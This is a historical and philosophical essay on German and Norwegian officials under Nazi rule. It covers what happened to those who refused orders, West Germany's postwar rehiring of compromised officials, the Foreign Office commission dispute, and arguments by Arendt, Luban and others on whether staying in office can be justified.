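| None | 49 |
| Reprimand, or a threat that nobody carried out | 15 |
| Transfer to another unit or back to Germany | 14 |
| Demotion or no further promotion | 7 |
| House arrest or an investigation, later dropped | 5 |
| A lesser part in the killing, such as digging the pit | 4 |
| Posting to a combat unit as punishment | 3 |
| Resignation or removal from the post | 3 |
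| Break-up of the officer's unit | 2 |
| Concentration camp | 1 |

Kitterman found no proof that anyone had lost his life for refusing, although one of the three men sent to the front died in action. Herbert Jäger's earlier German study (1967) found much the same in 103 cases, 54 of which had no bad consequences. The two studies overlap, so together they cover fewer than 188 separate cases. Kitterman kept collecting examples, and Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews* reports that he later had 135, still with no deaths for refusing.

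Much of this evidence comes from postwar testimony, often by the refusers themselves, so it would leave out anyone the SS had shot for refusing. But lawyers defending accused killers had a strong reason to look for such cases. According to JTA's *Study Punctures Myth About Members of the Nazi SS*, the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen found that the lawyers could not name anyone whom the regime had executed or sent to a concentration camp for refusing to kill Jews.

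Two thirds of Kitterman's refusers were officers, who knew the rules better and could appeal to their own superiors, so his study is weaker evidence about private soldiers. His cases are also not a random sample. Even if they were, the real risk of death could still be about 2 percent, by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases).

Nikolaus Hornig, a lawyer and police lieutenant, was the only man in the table who went to a concentration camp. In November 1941 his commander ordered him to have 780 Soviet prisoners shot. Hornig refused and told his men that the shooting was a crime. He spent about three years in detention, much of it at Buchenwald, but kept his rank and pay. Kitterman does not count this as a punishment for refusing, because the main charge was that Hornig had undermined morale by teaching his men that military law allowed them to refuse. That distinction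 is legally correct, but anyone thinking of persuading others to refuse would have seen Hornig's case as a serious warning.

Refusing was much safer than most people thought, but it usually did little for the victims. When the SS security service asked Bernhard Griese, a police commander, for men to shoot Jews, he travelled to Königsberg to get an order protecting his battalion. By the time he returned, the security service had shot 365 people itself. Another police officer, at Sumy in Ukraine, demanded to see a court's sentence against the people he was supposed to execute. He was not punished, and Kitterman reports that an order then barred his branch of the police from executions. That order cannot have had much effect, since police battalions went on shooting Jews in enormous numbers.

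Albert Battel, an army officer at Przemyśl in occupied Poland, helped to close the bridges to the SS in July 1942, forced his way into the ghetto with his unit and took 80 to 100 Jews into the army's headquarters. But the SS eventually seized the people he had protected. The army reprimanded Battel and sent him to the front, and Himmler planned to arrest him after the war. Battel needed his post to obstruct the SS, so his case supports staying in office, provided that the official actually obstructs the regime.

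### What people believed

According to Kitterman, soldiers and policemen commonly believed that anyone who disobeyed such an order risked death or endangered his family. They had reason to, because the army executed thousands of its own men for desertion and other offences. Refusals were also so rare that most soldiers would never have seen one go unpunished.

A frightened soldier who sincerely believed he had no choice may deserve to be excused, but his belief does not show that he had none. USHMM's *Ordinary Soldiers* describes an infantry battalion commander who ordered three company commanders in October 1941 to kill the Jews in their areas. One obeyed immediately and another reportedly refused. The third tried to ignore the order, but when it came in writing, he told his sergeant to carry it out and went back to his office.

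This excuse is weaker for senior officials than for soldiers. Schlegelberger signed the letter telling Kreyssig when his pension would begin, so by March 1942 he knew that a jurist could defy the ministry over mass murder and retire to his farm.

### Leaving together

Most of these people acted alone, and the regime could easily replace them. Whether it can do so when many people leave depends on how many others are willing and able to take their jobs:

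*Posts left empty = people who leave − willing and competent replacements*

Suppose a ministry has 100 lawyers and can find only 20 replacements. If one lawyer resigns, the ministry fills his post, but if all 100 resign, 80 posts stay empty. The argument that anyone who resigns will be replaced therefore holds for a lawyer who resigns alone, but not for all 100 resigning together.

The difficulty is getting people to act together, since nobody wants to be the only one who leaves. Beck could not persuade the German generals to resign with him in 1938, and the Leiden professors who wanted to refuse the "Aryan" declaration gave up because too few would join them. Two groups in Norway did succeed in acting together.

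In the autumn of 1940 the German commissioner in Norway, Josef Terboven, and the ministers he had appointed began interfering with the courts. When the Supreme Court protested, Terboven replied that its judges had no right to examine whether his decrees were lawful. The judges announced their resignation together in December. Terboven's government replaced them with Norwegian Nazis and sympathisers, while most lower-court judges stayed.

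After the resignation, worse people took over the country's highest court, which is consistent with the replacement argument. The court was small enough for the government to find other judges. But Terboven had already denied the judges the power that would have made staying useful, so they gave up less than it might seem. The judges also warned the public by leaving. The Lutheran bishops cited the resignation in their own protest early in 1941, and the chief justice, Paal Berg, later helped lead the underground resistance.

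The teachers' refusal was much larger. In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, the Norwegian Nazi leader whom the Germans had just made head of the government, ordered all teachers to join a new organisation and introduced compulsory service in a Nazi youth movement. The teachers' underground leaders circulated a short statement of refusal for each teacher to sign and post individually. By most estimates, at least 8,000 of about 12,000 did so.

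The government closed the schools for several weeks, and parents sent in protests too. In March the police arrested about 1,100 male teachers, and the authorities later shipped roughly 500 of them to Kirkenes, in the Arctic, for forced labour. At least one died. Most of the others still refused to join the teachers' organisation. The schools reopened without the teachers accepting membership, and the last prisoners came home that November. Quisling had to shelve his plan to make the organisation a building block of a fascist state.

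At least 8,000 teachers refused, and the police arrested at most about one in seven of them. If only a hundred had refused, the police could have arrested them all. Each arrest also left the schools shorter of teachers. The teachers rejected one demand without resigning and said they would go on teaching, so the government had to either remove people it needed or give way.

Joint refusal did not always work, even in Norway. In August 1943 a police officer, Gunnar Eilifsen, refused to have several young women arrested for avoiding labour service. The authorities passed a retroactive law to execute him. The Germans then arrested hundreds of policemen, and more than 200 who would not declare their loyalty were sent to the Stutthof concentration camp. The occupiers probably thought that armed policemen they could not trust were more dangerous than a shortage of police. Kitterman's reassuring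 figures concern Germans who refused to kill, so a Norwegian policeman could not have relied on them to judge his own risk.

### When leaving made a difference

To stop an institution from working, a joint resignation has to be large compared with the supply of replacements. Prussia's courts kept working after the purge of 1933, so resignations on the same small scale would not have stopped them. A much smaller group could matter where few others could do the job, as with bankers whom foreign creditors trusted.

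Resignations would have hurt the regime more in 1933, when the Nazi Party had few trained administrators of its own, than in 1937, when it had had four years to find and promote them. But officials who resigned early had to decide before they knew how far the regime would go. Waiting could strengthen their position only if the government still needed them later, as Germany needed the Danish cabinet that withdrew in August 1943.

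An official who is easy to replace may still warn others by resigning, but only if they learn why. The Norwegian judges' reasons for resigning reached the bishops within weeks. Beck's resignation was secret, so it could not encourage another general to follow him.

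## How the defence was accepted in West Germany and later challenged by historians

After 1945 West Germany took back most of the officials who had stayed at their posts, and was often suspicious of the few who had refused or left. To escape punishment, officials at first claimed that they had prevented something worse. By the early 1950s the same claim was helping them find work.

### From questionnaire to verdict

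The American zone had the most ambitious denazification procedure. From March 1946 a case went through four steps:

1. Every adult filled in a form about his or her offices and memberships.
2. A German prosecutor used the form to propose one of five categories. The law presumed that anyone who had held certain ranks belonged in one of the two gravest.
3. The accused tried to disprove this before a panel of local Germans, usually with written testimonials.
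4. The panel chose a category and a penalty, which could be a fine, loss of property, loss of the vote or exclusion from public office for up to ten years.

The accused was presumed guilty, so he needed people to vouch for him. Germans called such a testimonial a *Persilschein*, after a brand of washing powder.

*The German Foreign Office and the Past* (Frei and Hayes, 2011) describes how diplomats wrote statements for one another to present to denazification panels. The writer would recall that a colleague had expressed doubts about a measure or evaded an order, and would conclude that he had "remained decent". Many diplomats concealed more serious facts, such as membership of the SS. The panels became less and less willing to question these accounts. Under Allied rules, all senior career diplomats should have come before a panel as presumed offenders, but the panels classified almost none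 of them as offenders.

Historians usually give the following results for the three western zones:

| Category | People | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Major offenders | 1,667 | under 0.1% |
| Offenders | 23,060 | 0.6% |
| Lesser offenders | 150,425 | 4% |
| Followers | about 1 million | 27% |
| Exonerated | about 1.2 million | 33% |
| No classification, often because of an amnesty | about 1.3 million | 35% |

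This was partly because the panels dealt with many minor cases first, so some of the worst came up only in 1948, when the Americans were preoccupied with the Cold War and wanted to finish.

The testimonials were also poor evidence, even of private disapproval. Two officials who each needed a statement could easily write one for the other, and neither had any reason to mention the people their department had helped persecute.

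### The amnesties and Article 131

Parliament then passed two amnesties. The first, in December 1949, pardoned offences that carried up to six months in prison, and nearly 800,000 people benefited. Most had committed offences no worse than black-market trading, but the law also covered minor Nazi crimes. The second, in 1954, covered acts committed in the last months of the war, which could include manslaughter, if the perpetrators faced up to three years in prison and had believed that duty or orders required them to act.

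Article 131 of the Basic Law, the West German constitution of 1949, required parliament to decide what would happen to public employees who had lost their posts since the surrender. In May 1951 parliament passed a law, with no votes against, that made public employers reserve a fifth of their posts for these people. According to JTA's *Reinstatement and Pensions for Gestapo Men Demanded in Germany*, a few years later dismissed officials were entitled to reinstatement and a full pension unless they had been career members of the Gestapo or the SS security service, or a denazification board had classed them as top Nazis. A party representing refugees wanted to abolish these exceptions. Its chairman, Theodor Oberländer, a former Storm Troop officer, was a federal minister at the time.

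About 430,000 people came under the law. Most were refugees from the east or former career soldiers and had not been dismissed for their politics. More than 50,000 were officials who had lost their jobs through denazification. By a commonly cited count, only about 1,000 of those officials were permanently excluded.

Some former officials sued for all their old rights, arguing that the civil service had continued unbroken from one state to the next. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this in December 1953, holding that every official's appointment had ended on 8 May 1945 because the Nazis had turned the civil service into an instrument of their rule and bound its members personally to Hitler. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, objected that most officials had continued to feel bound to the state and its legitimate tasks. This was the officials'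 own account of themselves, and many of the judges who endorsed it had served before 1945. The Constitutional Court repeated its view in 1957, but by then the ruling made little practical difference to officials whom the law of 1951 had already restored.

### Hans Globke

Hans Globke, who had worked with Lösener and Stuckart at the Interior Ministry, became the most powerful civil servant in West Germany. He was a Catholic lawyer who had never belonged to the Nazi Party, though only because it had rejected his application.

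In 1936 Globke and Stuckart published a commentary on the Nuremberg Laws. A German legal commentary explains clause by clause how to apply a statute, so a registrar unsure whether two people could marry might look up the answer in their book. Globke also worked on the 1938 rules that forced Jews to add "Israel" or "Sara" to their names.

After the war, Globke said he had interpreted the laws narrowly to protect people of mixed descent and had stayed at the ministry to keep the Catholic Church informed. Konrad von Preysing, the Bishop of Berlin and an opponent of the Nazis, confirmed that Globke had passed on warnings. Members of the resistance also spoke in his defence, and a denazification panel exonerated him.

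Preysing's statement is better evidence than a letter from a fellow official, because Preysing had no career in the ministry to save. Globke probably used his post to help some people. The argument about the commentary is much weaker. A generous interpretation could help someone with two Jewish grandparents, but a clear explanation of the laws also made them easier to enforce against someone with four. In April 1938 Frick recommended Globke for promotion and credited him with an outstanding part in producing the racial laws. Frick may have exaggerated to get him the promotion, but his letter suggests that Globke was not known for obstruction.

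Globke testified in the Ministries Case that he had known Jews were being killed in large numbers. Lösener had asked for a transfer when he learned of a massacre, but Globke remained at the ministry until the end of the war.

Adenauer brought Globke into the Chancellery in 1949. In 1950 Adolf Arndt, a Social Democrat whom the Nazis had persecuted because of his Jewish father, attacked Globke's record in parliament. Adenauer still made Globke the Chancellery's chief of staff in October 1953. He reportedly answered such criticism by saying that you don't throw out dirty water until you have clean water. Globke stayed until Adenauer retired in October 1963, and had a large say in appointments throughout the government.

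East Germany's supreme court tried Globke in his absence that summer and sentenced him to life imprisonment. Because the trial was propaganda, West Germans found it easier to dismiss the documents it used, many of which were genuine. The affair was also awkward for the government abroad. CIA files released in 2006 show that when *Life* magazine bought Eichmann's memoirs in 1960, the agency had a reference to Globke removed.

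### The diplomats return

The Foreign Office is the clearest example of how the defence became a hiring policy, because several people listed its anti-Nazi officials. Fritz Kolbe, an official who had been passing secret documents to American intelligence, compiled one such list in April 1945. He assessed 104 staff above clerical rank who were still in Berlin, and judged nine to be anti-Nazi and another 28 employable after a warning. He wanted to dismiss the other 67.

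Over the next six months the Americans received more flattering lists from the diplomats Herbert Blankenhorn, Emil von Rintelen and Erich Kordt, who had carried Weizsäcker's warnings to London. Frei and Hayes compared the three lists and found 83 names altogether, of which only three appeared on every list. Only one of Kolbe's nine anti-Nazis appeared on any of them. Some differences were to be expected because the lists covered somewhat different groups of staff, but so little overlap suggests that each diplomat was mostly vouching for his friends.

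Wilhelm Melchers, who had run the Near East desk, offered a more persuasive account in February 1946. He wrote that Adam von Trott zu Solz, a diplomat whom the regime executed after the July plot, had told him two days before the attempt that the ministry was still "healthy" at its core. Trott could no longer confirm or deny this. Melchers later helped to organise Weizsäcker's defence and, with Blankenhorn, influenced recruitment for the new West German service.

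West Germany had promised the Allies not to hire diplomats who had belonged to the Nazi Party, but it soon began hiring them. In 1952 a parliamentary committee surveyed 237 senior staff and found that almost half were former members, including 69 percent of the 129 who had served in the old Foreign Office. Of the 22 senior appointees it examined, the committee declared three unsuitable for any post and three more, including Melchers, unsuitable for the personnel department. The government ignored most of these recommendations, and that October Adenauer told parliament to stop "sniffing around for Nazis". The number of former Party members in the senior service rose from 58 in 1950 to 325 in 1954, when they made up a larger share of the ministry than Party members had in 1937.

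Diplomats who had broken with the regime found it much harder to return to the foreign ministry. Wolfgang zu Putlitz had defected to Britain from his post in the Netherlands in October 1939. Melchers blocked his return by citing a dead superior, who had supposedly said that Putlitz defected because someone was blackmailing him over his homosexuality. Ambassadors invented reasons not to accept Werner Peiser, a reinstated Jewish official. The ministry refused to employ Kolbe. For almost fifty years it also declined to honour Rudolf von Scheliha, a diplomat executed in 1942, because it believed the Gestapo's claim that the Soviet Union had paid him.

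Frei and Hayes argue that these decisions signalled that staying at one's post in silent dissent had been the right way to survive the dictatorship, and that anyone who had done otherwise was suspect. In 1979 the ministry still claimed in a brochure that it had offered "tenacious" resistance "without being able to prevent the worst".

### Did rehiring help democracy?

The best argument for taking these officials back is that the new state survived. Many Weimar officials had despised the republic they worked for, and West Germany could have faced hundreds of thousands of embittered former officials and soldiers. West Germany gave these men and women salaries and pensions, and few of them tried to undermine the state. In 1983 the philosopher Hermann Lübbe argued that a discreet silence about individual pasts had helped West Germans become citizens of a democracy.

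In *The German Foreign Office Revisited* (2011), the Holocaust historian Christopher Browning supports part of this argument. He finds that the returning diplomats did not hinder Adenauer's alliance with the West or Willy Brandt's later opening to eastern Europe. Many had adapted to the Nazis out of opportunism or obedience, and they adapted to democracy for the same reasons.

But the government could have kept former officials content by paying their pensions, without giving them influential posts or involving Melchers in recruitment. The need for experience was also not a good reason to hire so many former Party members as diplomats, because more than half of those in the senior service in 1952 had never been diplomats before.

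The policy also had victims. Until 1969 the Foreign Office ran a legal protection agency that compiled lists of Germans wanted for crimes abroad and had the Red Cross warn them against travelling to countries where they might be arrested. Those it helped early on included Klaus Barbie and Kurt Lischka, two former Gestapo chiefs in occupied France. Werner Junker, the ambassador to Argentina in the late 1950s, did not try to find Eichmann, although a German court had ordered Eichmann's arrest and two of Eichmann's sons had collected passports from the embassy under their own names.

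### An argument about obituaries

In 2003, people inside the Foreign Office seriously challenged its account of its past. Mentel (2012), in *Die Debatte um "Das Amt und die Vergangenheit"*, traces the dispute to the staff magazine's admiring obituary of Franz Nüßlein, a former consul general. Nüßlein had handled clemency petitions in occupied Prague, and Czechoslovakia had expelled him in 1955 as a war criminal who had not received an amnesty. The Foreign Office rehired him and kept his personnel file in a safe.

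Marga Henseler, a retired employee, wrote to the foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, to object. Her letter did not reach him, so she tried again through the chancellor. In September 2003 Fischer ended the ministry's obituaries for former members of Nazi organisations. The ministry then applied the rule to Franz Krapf, a former ambassador who had belonged to the SS. In response, well over a hundred retired ambassadors and state secretaries, whom ministry staff called "the mummies", signed a large death notice for him in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

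Serving diplomats joined the protest, and in July 2005 Fischer appointed an independent commission of historians. This was a way to end a personnel dispute, but it also fitted a wider change in attitudes. Surmann argues in *The Transformation of Holocaust Memory* that in the 1990s Western societies came to see confronting their postwar failures as morally admirable.

The commission's report, *Das Amt und die Vergangenheit* ("The Ministry and the Past"), came out in October 2010. Frei, Hayes, Eckart Conze and Moshe Zimmermann wrote the 880-page book, which sold about 80,000 copies.

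### What the commission found

The commission concluded that German diplomats had known about Nazi crimes and taken part in them. Hardly any had resigned in 1933, and the ministry quickly began to defend the persecution of Jews to foreign governments. Weizsäcker told a Swiss envoy in November 1938 that Jews who did not leave Germany would sooner or later face complete annihilation, yet he blocked several proposals that would have helped more of them leave.

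In 1941, Felix Benzler, a career diplomat in Serbia, wanted 8,000 Jews removed. The German Foreign Ministry sent Franz Rademacher, its specialist on Jewish affairs, who wrote on his expenses claim that the purpose of his trip was "Liquidation of Jews in Belgrade". When deportations from Germany began, the ministry asked the SS for advance notice so that it could prepare misleading answers for foreigners.

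Frei and Hayes count only a handful of real resisters among the ministry's 6,500 employees in 1943. One was Gerhart Feine, who worked with the Swiss vice-consul in Budapest in 1944 to put 50,000 Jews under Swiss protection. His work shows that a diplomat could achieve a great deal from inside the ministry, although very few tried.

### The critics and the replies

Most early reviews were favourable, but several prominent historians attacked the report. Hans Mommsen, a historian of Nazi Germany, said that it concentrated too much on the Holocaust, used documents without regard to their context and made sweeping judgements. He suggested that its authors should have taken an introductory course in history. He also said that they had ignored the published collection of German diplomatic documents, but Frei and Hayes pointed out that the report cites it dozens of times.

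Hürter, whose work had badly damaged the reputation of the Army Group Centre plotters, had more substantial objections. In *The German Foreign Office, the Nazi Dictatorship, and the Holocaust* (2011), he accepted that the diplomats' response to the early persecution of the Jews had been shameful. But he thought the report treated the ministry as far more uniform than it was. Career diplomats continued to run traditional diplomacy, while newcomers from the Party took most of the posts dealing with racial policy and occupied countries. At least 28 of the newcomers came from the private foreign-policy office that Ribbentrop had run for the Party.

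Career officials who made the replacement argument were right to expect Party men to take over the worst work. But the Party men did so while the career officials were still at the ministry, so staying had not kept them out.

Hürter also rejected the report's claim that a meeting between Hitler and Ribbentrop on 17 September 1941 decided the fate of Germany's Jews. Almost no other research supports that claim, and by then Ribbentrop seldom took part in major decisions. Hürter seems right, which would mean that the ministry had a smaller part in deciding on the murders than the report claimed, but not a smaller part in carrying them out.

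Richard Evans, a British historian of Nazi Germany, called the report "deeply flawed" and detected "a whiff of the witch-hunt". He complained that it barely covered the preparations for war. Frei and Hayes denied this, and added that of the ten senior diplomats tried after the war, only the two foreign ministers were ultimately convicted of planning aggression. The small number of convictions is a poor reason for a historian to leave something out, since a court may acquit for lack of proof. But Evans praised the chapters on the early postwar years and agreed that the report had destroyed the legend that the ministry had resisted the regime.

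Browning broadly defended the report but wanted finer distinctions, and he thought it had missed the most interesting thing about Melchers. In 1943 the SS wanted to deport 2,400 Turkish Jews from occupied France, and Turkey showed no interest in taking them back. Melchers argued that deporting them would damage relations with a neutral country, and held out for seven months until the Turkish government changed its mind. He had earlier protected Jews from Palestine by warning of reprisals against German settlers there, but he also supported broadcasts urging Arabs to kill Jews.

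Melchers used his post and a practical argument to save people whom the SS wanted to kill, as many of his colleagues falsely claimed to have done. His motives mattered much less to the people he protected than the seven months did. Frei and Hayes mention the Turkish case but stress that those motives were purely pragmatic.

Daniel Koerfer, the grandson of a diplomat who had opposed Hitler, called the report a "book of revenge" and thought it should have presented the resisters as examples to follow. Conze worsened the dispute by telling an interviewer that the ministry had been a "criminal organisation". The phrase does not appear in the report, and few of the report's supporters would defend it.

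The authors answered that a general history must draw conclusions beyond individual cases, and that the Holocaust was the central question. Zimmermann accused Hürter of joining a campaign to clear the supposedly decent diplomats. The accusation was unfair, because Hürter had called those diplomats' conduct shameful.

Mentel does not think the dispute divides neatly into supporters and opponents, or into left and right. Several participants had links to the ministry's archive or to the institute that edited its documents, and scholarly objections became mixed up with the older quarrel over the obituaries. In *Das Auswärtige Amt in der NS-Diktatur*, Hürter and Mayer (2014) later collected research on what historians had settled and what they still disputed. Brechtken (2015) praised the precision of Evans's critique but faulted Koerfer's own book for oversimplifying research on the Holocaust.

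### Other ministries

The Foreign Office report prompted other government bodies to commission histories. Mentel lists projects at the finance, economics and justice ministries and at the foreign and domestic intelligence services. The later studies confirmed that the Foreign Office had been typical.

The historians who examined the Justice Ministry reported in 2016 that 90 of the 170 lawyers in its leading posts between 1949 and 1973 had belonged to the Nazi Party. The share peaked at 77 percent in 1957. At the Interior Ministry it reached about two thirds in 1961. A 2021 study of the federal prosecutors found that, as late as 1966, ten of the eleven most senior were former Party members.

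Party membership is a crude measure, because it counts a clerk who joined to keep his job the same as a committed Nazi, and it leaves out Globke. The Interior Ministry study compares West Germany with East Germany, where only about 14 percent of the equivalent ministry's senior staff had been Nazi Party members. A state could evidently run a ministry with fewer of them. But East Germany filled its posts with loyal communists and built another dictatorship, so its example does not show that West Germany could have found enough trained democrats.

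The most serious evidence that rehiring did harm also comes from the Justice Ministry. As a prosecutor at a Nazi special court, Eduard Dreher had sought death sentences for minor offences. He later became one of the ministry's leading experts on criminal law. In 1968 parliament passed a technical law that his section had helped to prepare. One clause reduced the maximum penalty for accomplices to murder who had not shared the killer's base motives, such as racial hatred. The lower penalty brought a shorter time limit for prosecution, and in 1969 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that this limit had expired in 1960 for Nazi crimes.

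Prosecutors in Berlin had been preparing a large case against former staff of Himmler's security headquarters, many of whom had organised murder from their desks, but most of the case collapsed. Members of parliament had passed the clause without noticing its consequence. Historians suspect that Dreher knew what it would do, but nobody has proved this.

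## Whether staying can be justified: Hannah Arendt and her critics

In 1964, the year after Globke retired, Hannah Arendt rejected nearly all of the defence made by officials who said they had stayed to prevent something worse. She had fled Germany in 1933 and was now facing furious criticism of her book on Eichmann's trial. Her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* summarised the defence she kept hearing, that those who stayed had given the devil his due without selling him their souls, while those who withdrew had thought only of themselves.

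### Arendt's argument

Her case against these officials has four steps:

1. In politics, obedience is support. A child obeys, but an adult who carries out a government's orders is helping it, so the right question for an official is "Why did you support?"
2. People who choose a lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil".
3. Totalitarian regimes exploit this to accustom officials to greater evils. The Nazis introduced anti-Jewish measures gradually, and people accepted each one on the ground that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.
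4. No ruler can achieve anything without helpers. If enough people refused their support, even without rebelling, the regime could not act.

Arendt agreed with the officials that if one of them had not done the work, somebody else could and would have, because a bureaucracy makes everyone in it replaceable. In her view, this did not excuse the official, because a court tries a person rather than a system and can ask a man who calls himself a cog why he became one or remained one.

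She also thought that staying might have made political sense if officials had overthrown Hitler, or at least tried to, in the very early years. But few of the people who used this defence were conspirators. Most were civil servants whose expertise both Hitler's government and Adenauer's needed.

Arendt wanted officials to withdraw from public life, as a few Germans had done, but did not ask them to be heroes. In her account, these people had asked themselves whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things, and did not expect their refusal to improve the world. To the charge that they were irresponsible, she replied that political responsibility requires at least a little power, and that it takes some honesty to admit having none.

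Arendt said that most of her argument applied to totalitarian states, where everyone in public life was implicated in the regime's crimes. She thought that under an ordinary dictatorship, private life and unpolitical work could go on, and the government aimed its crimes at open opponents. The economists who served Franco and Pinochet therefore fall largely outside her argument, although her points about obedience would apply to them too.

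### What evidence can settle

Johannes Lang points out in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) that Arendt condemned the perpetrators morally and explained their behaviour in the same argument. It helps to separate the two. How much an official's obedience helped the regime is a question of fact, and Arendt's claims about forgetting, conditioning and the regime's dependence on its helpers are also factual. Archival evidence cannot settle the moral questions of whether he should answer for the help he gave and whether he ought to refuse anything he could not live with afterwards.

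The evidence that people forget is mixed. Hellmuth Stieff's letters from the Eastern Front show that he had hardened to the shootings he ordered but felt guilty about them, so he had not forgotten.

Events in the Netherlands fit the claim about conditioning. In less than ten weeks in 1940, the Germans moved from a ban on appointing Jewish officials to an order to remove them, and the secretaries-general gave way each time. But this does not prove that the Germans planned the sequence to wear officials down, since they may just have been finding out how much the secretaries-general would accept.

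Arendt was right that the regime depended on its officials. But she wrote of "enough people" refusing without saying how many would be enough or how they would find each other.

### Luban's two lawyers

Luban was inclined to agree with Arendt when he began his study. He reasoned that if an official could do real good even under Hitler, she must also be wrong about officials in less repressive states. He therefore compared Lösener, who narrowed the anti-Jewish laws he helped to write, with Moltke, who pressed the armed forces to obey the laws of war. Luban gives four reasons why such an official might have to quit, and argues that none of them applied to these two:

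- **He can do no good by staying.** Both men saved lives, though perhaps fewer than they thought.
- **His resignation would do good, perhaps by inspiring others.** Luban sees nothing in the record to suggest that either man's would have.
- **Staying will corrupt his judgment.** Luban finds that both men kept the principles they had started with.
- **By staying he helps to corrupt the people around him, who take his presence for approval.** Luban accepts that this may happen, but thinks the good these two did far outweighed it.

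The claim about uncorrupted judgment is hard to accept in Lösener's case. He started out wanting Jews to live in Germany as tolerated second-class residents, so his views were already closer to the regime's than Moltke's were. He ended up drafting a letter that recommended sterilising half-Jews. Luban can reply that the letter was a tactic and that Lösener's aim had not changed. But a man who will sign worse and worse things for the same aim is close to what Arendt described. Neither man resigned in protest, so their cases also provide little evidence of what a resignation would have achieved.

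Luban does not think that everyone in such a post may stay. He sets three conditions:

1. The official must keep trying to do some good or prevent some concrete harm. If he becomes complacent, he loses his justification.
2. He needs firm confidence in his own judgment, because loyalty to colleagues and a sense of professional duty will pull him the other way. Luban suspects that resisting helps to keep this judgment firm, since anyone who has argued a position openly would be embarrassed to abandon it.
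3. He needs allies, or at least silent sympathisers, because without them he will not have enough room for manoeuvre. If he has none, he is taking part in an evil that he cannot reduce, and Luban agrees with Arendt that he should leave.

Luban says that his two lawyers were not representative. He chose them because each could plausibly claim to have achieved a lesser evil. Two such cases refute the claim that everyone who stays deceives or corrupts himself, but they can't show how often staying works. The historians of the Foreign Office found only a handful of real resisters among 6,500 employees. Many of those employees were clerks with little chance to resist, but the count is still a better guide to how often staying works than Moltke's career.

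Reasoning from Nazi Germany to milder governments is also weaker than it looks, as Luban admits in a footnote. He knows a law professor who was once a tax lawyer for the American government. When the Reagan administration wanted to let racially discriminatory religious universities keep their tax exemption, she objected that this was illegal, and her superiors fired her immediately. Although she was in far less danger than Moltke, she had less room to object without losing her job.

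Luban's best argument against Arendt is that very few people will leave their posts. Her advice would have brought down the regime if everyone had followed it, but an official has to decide knowing that most of his colleagues will stay.

### Degrees of complicity

Arendt asked whether a person had taken part at all. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's short account of their 2013 book, treats complicity as a matter of degree. Lepora is a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin is a philosopher. They define complicity as a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, to cause someone else's wrongdoing. People who commit the wrong together are more than complicit, and someone whose involvement has no causal effect is less than complicit.

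They use four factors to judge how much blame an accomplice deserves:

- *Badness* is how wrong the main act was.
- *Responsibility* depends on whether he acted voluntarily, knew that he was contributing and knew that the act was wrong.
- *Contribution* depends on such things as how central his part was, how close it came to the harm and whether anyone could reverse it.
- *Shared purpose* is how far he wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

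*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a reader's guide to the book, gives their formula for combining these factors:

*Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)*

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, so his blame is zero. An official who privately rejects all of the regime's aims shares no purpose with it, but the first half of the formula can still give a high figure, so private disapproval reduces blame without removing it. Nobody can measure these factors in numbers, so the formula is most useful for checking which ones matter.

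Luban applies the four factors to his two lawyers:

| Factor | Lösener | Moltke |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | The persecution of German Jews | The war crimes of the German armed forces |
| Responsibility | He stayed knowingly and voluntarily | He stayed knowingly and voluntarily |
| Contribution | He helped to draft the laws, and narrowed them | None, except perhaps by lending the regime a respected name |
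| Shared purpose | Considerable: he was a Nazi by conviction, though he opposed persecution | None |

Moltke's contribution is close to zero if war crimes are the only wrong considered, but Germany was also waging a war of aggression, and he worked for the German high command. He planned to argue that "what is international law is good for the conduct of the war". He may have chosen this argument only because his superiors would listen to it, but if it was right, his advice helped the war effort a little.

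Other lawyers would have drafted the persecuting clauses without Lösener and, Luban thinks, made them cover more people. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution like his "potentially essential", meaning that the wrong would have depended on it in some circumstances but not all. Their example is a back-up assassin, who matters only if the first one misses. Being replaceable reduces an official's contribution to the wrong but does not eliminate it.

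Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", a view quoted in a review of *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs*. The review gives the example of Oskar Schindler, the industrialist who contributed to the German war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. Lepora and Goodin want such a person to recognise early that his complicity needs justifying, and to keep calling the lesser evil an evil. This is a sensible response to Arendt's fear that people who choose the lesser evil forget that it is evil, though it depends on the official being honest with himself.

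The reviewer expects some readers to find this approach too concerned with consequences. Arendt cited a much stricter rule from the Talmud, that a community must not surrender one man even for the security of all. The Supreme Court for the British Zone took a position close to this rule in the case of the asylum doctors.

The philosopher Avishai Margalit takes a position between these two. According to Luban, he distinguishes bad compromises from rotten ones, which nobody may make. Compromising with radical evil is rotten, but Margalit thinks that a compromise with Nazis to save people from death and humiliation is merely bad. Lösener's exemptions would be merely bad too if one could judge them alone. The distinction is harder to apply to a decree that exempted some people and persecuted the rest.

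### The effectiveness trap

Officials can easily put off meeting Luban's first condition, that they keep resisting. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes how officials in Washington did so. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, and Luban counts him among the first officials to resign in protest at the Vietnam War. The officials he described served an elected government, not a criminal state, but their reasoning was similar to that of officials who stayed in authoritarian regimes.

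Thomson wrote that an official's most valuable asset is his "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections. An official loses it if he opposes his superiors too often, so he gives way on one issue to have influence on the next. He does not resign either, because he would then lose even a small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson called this a trap because the official can use the same reasoning every time.

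Keeping quiet is useful only if a more important issue arises later, the official still has influence then, and he speaks up. If these three conditions are independent and each has an even chance of being met, his silence gives him a one-in-eight chance of being heard later. Weizsäcker stayed in office for another year after he consented to the deportation from France, but apart from helping to stop the Dutch decree, he achieved little with the influence he had kept.

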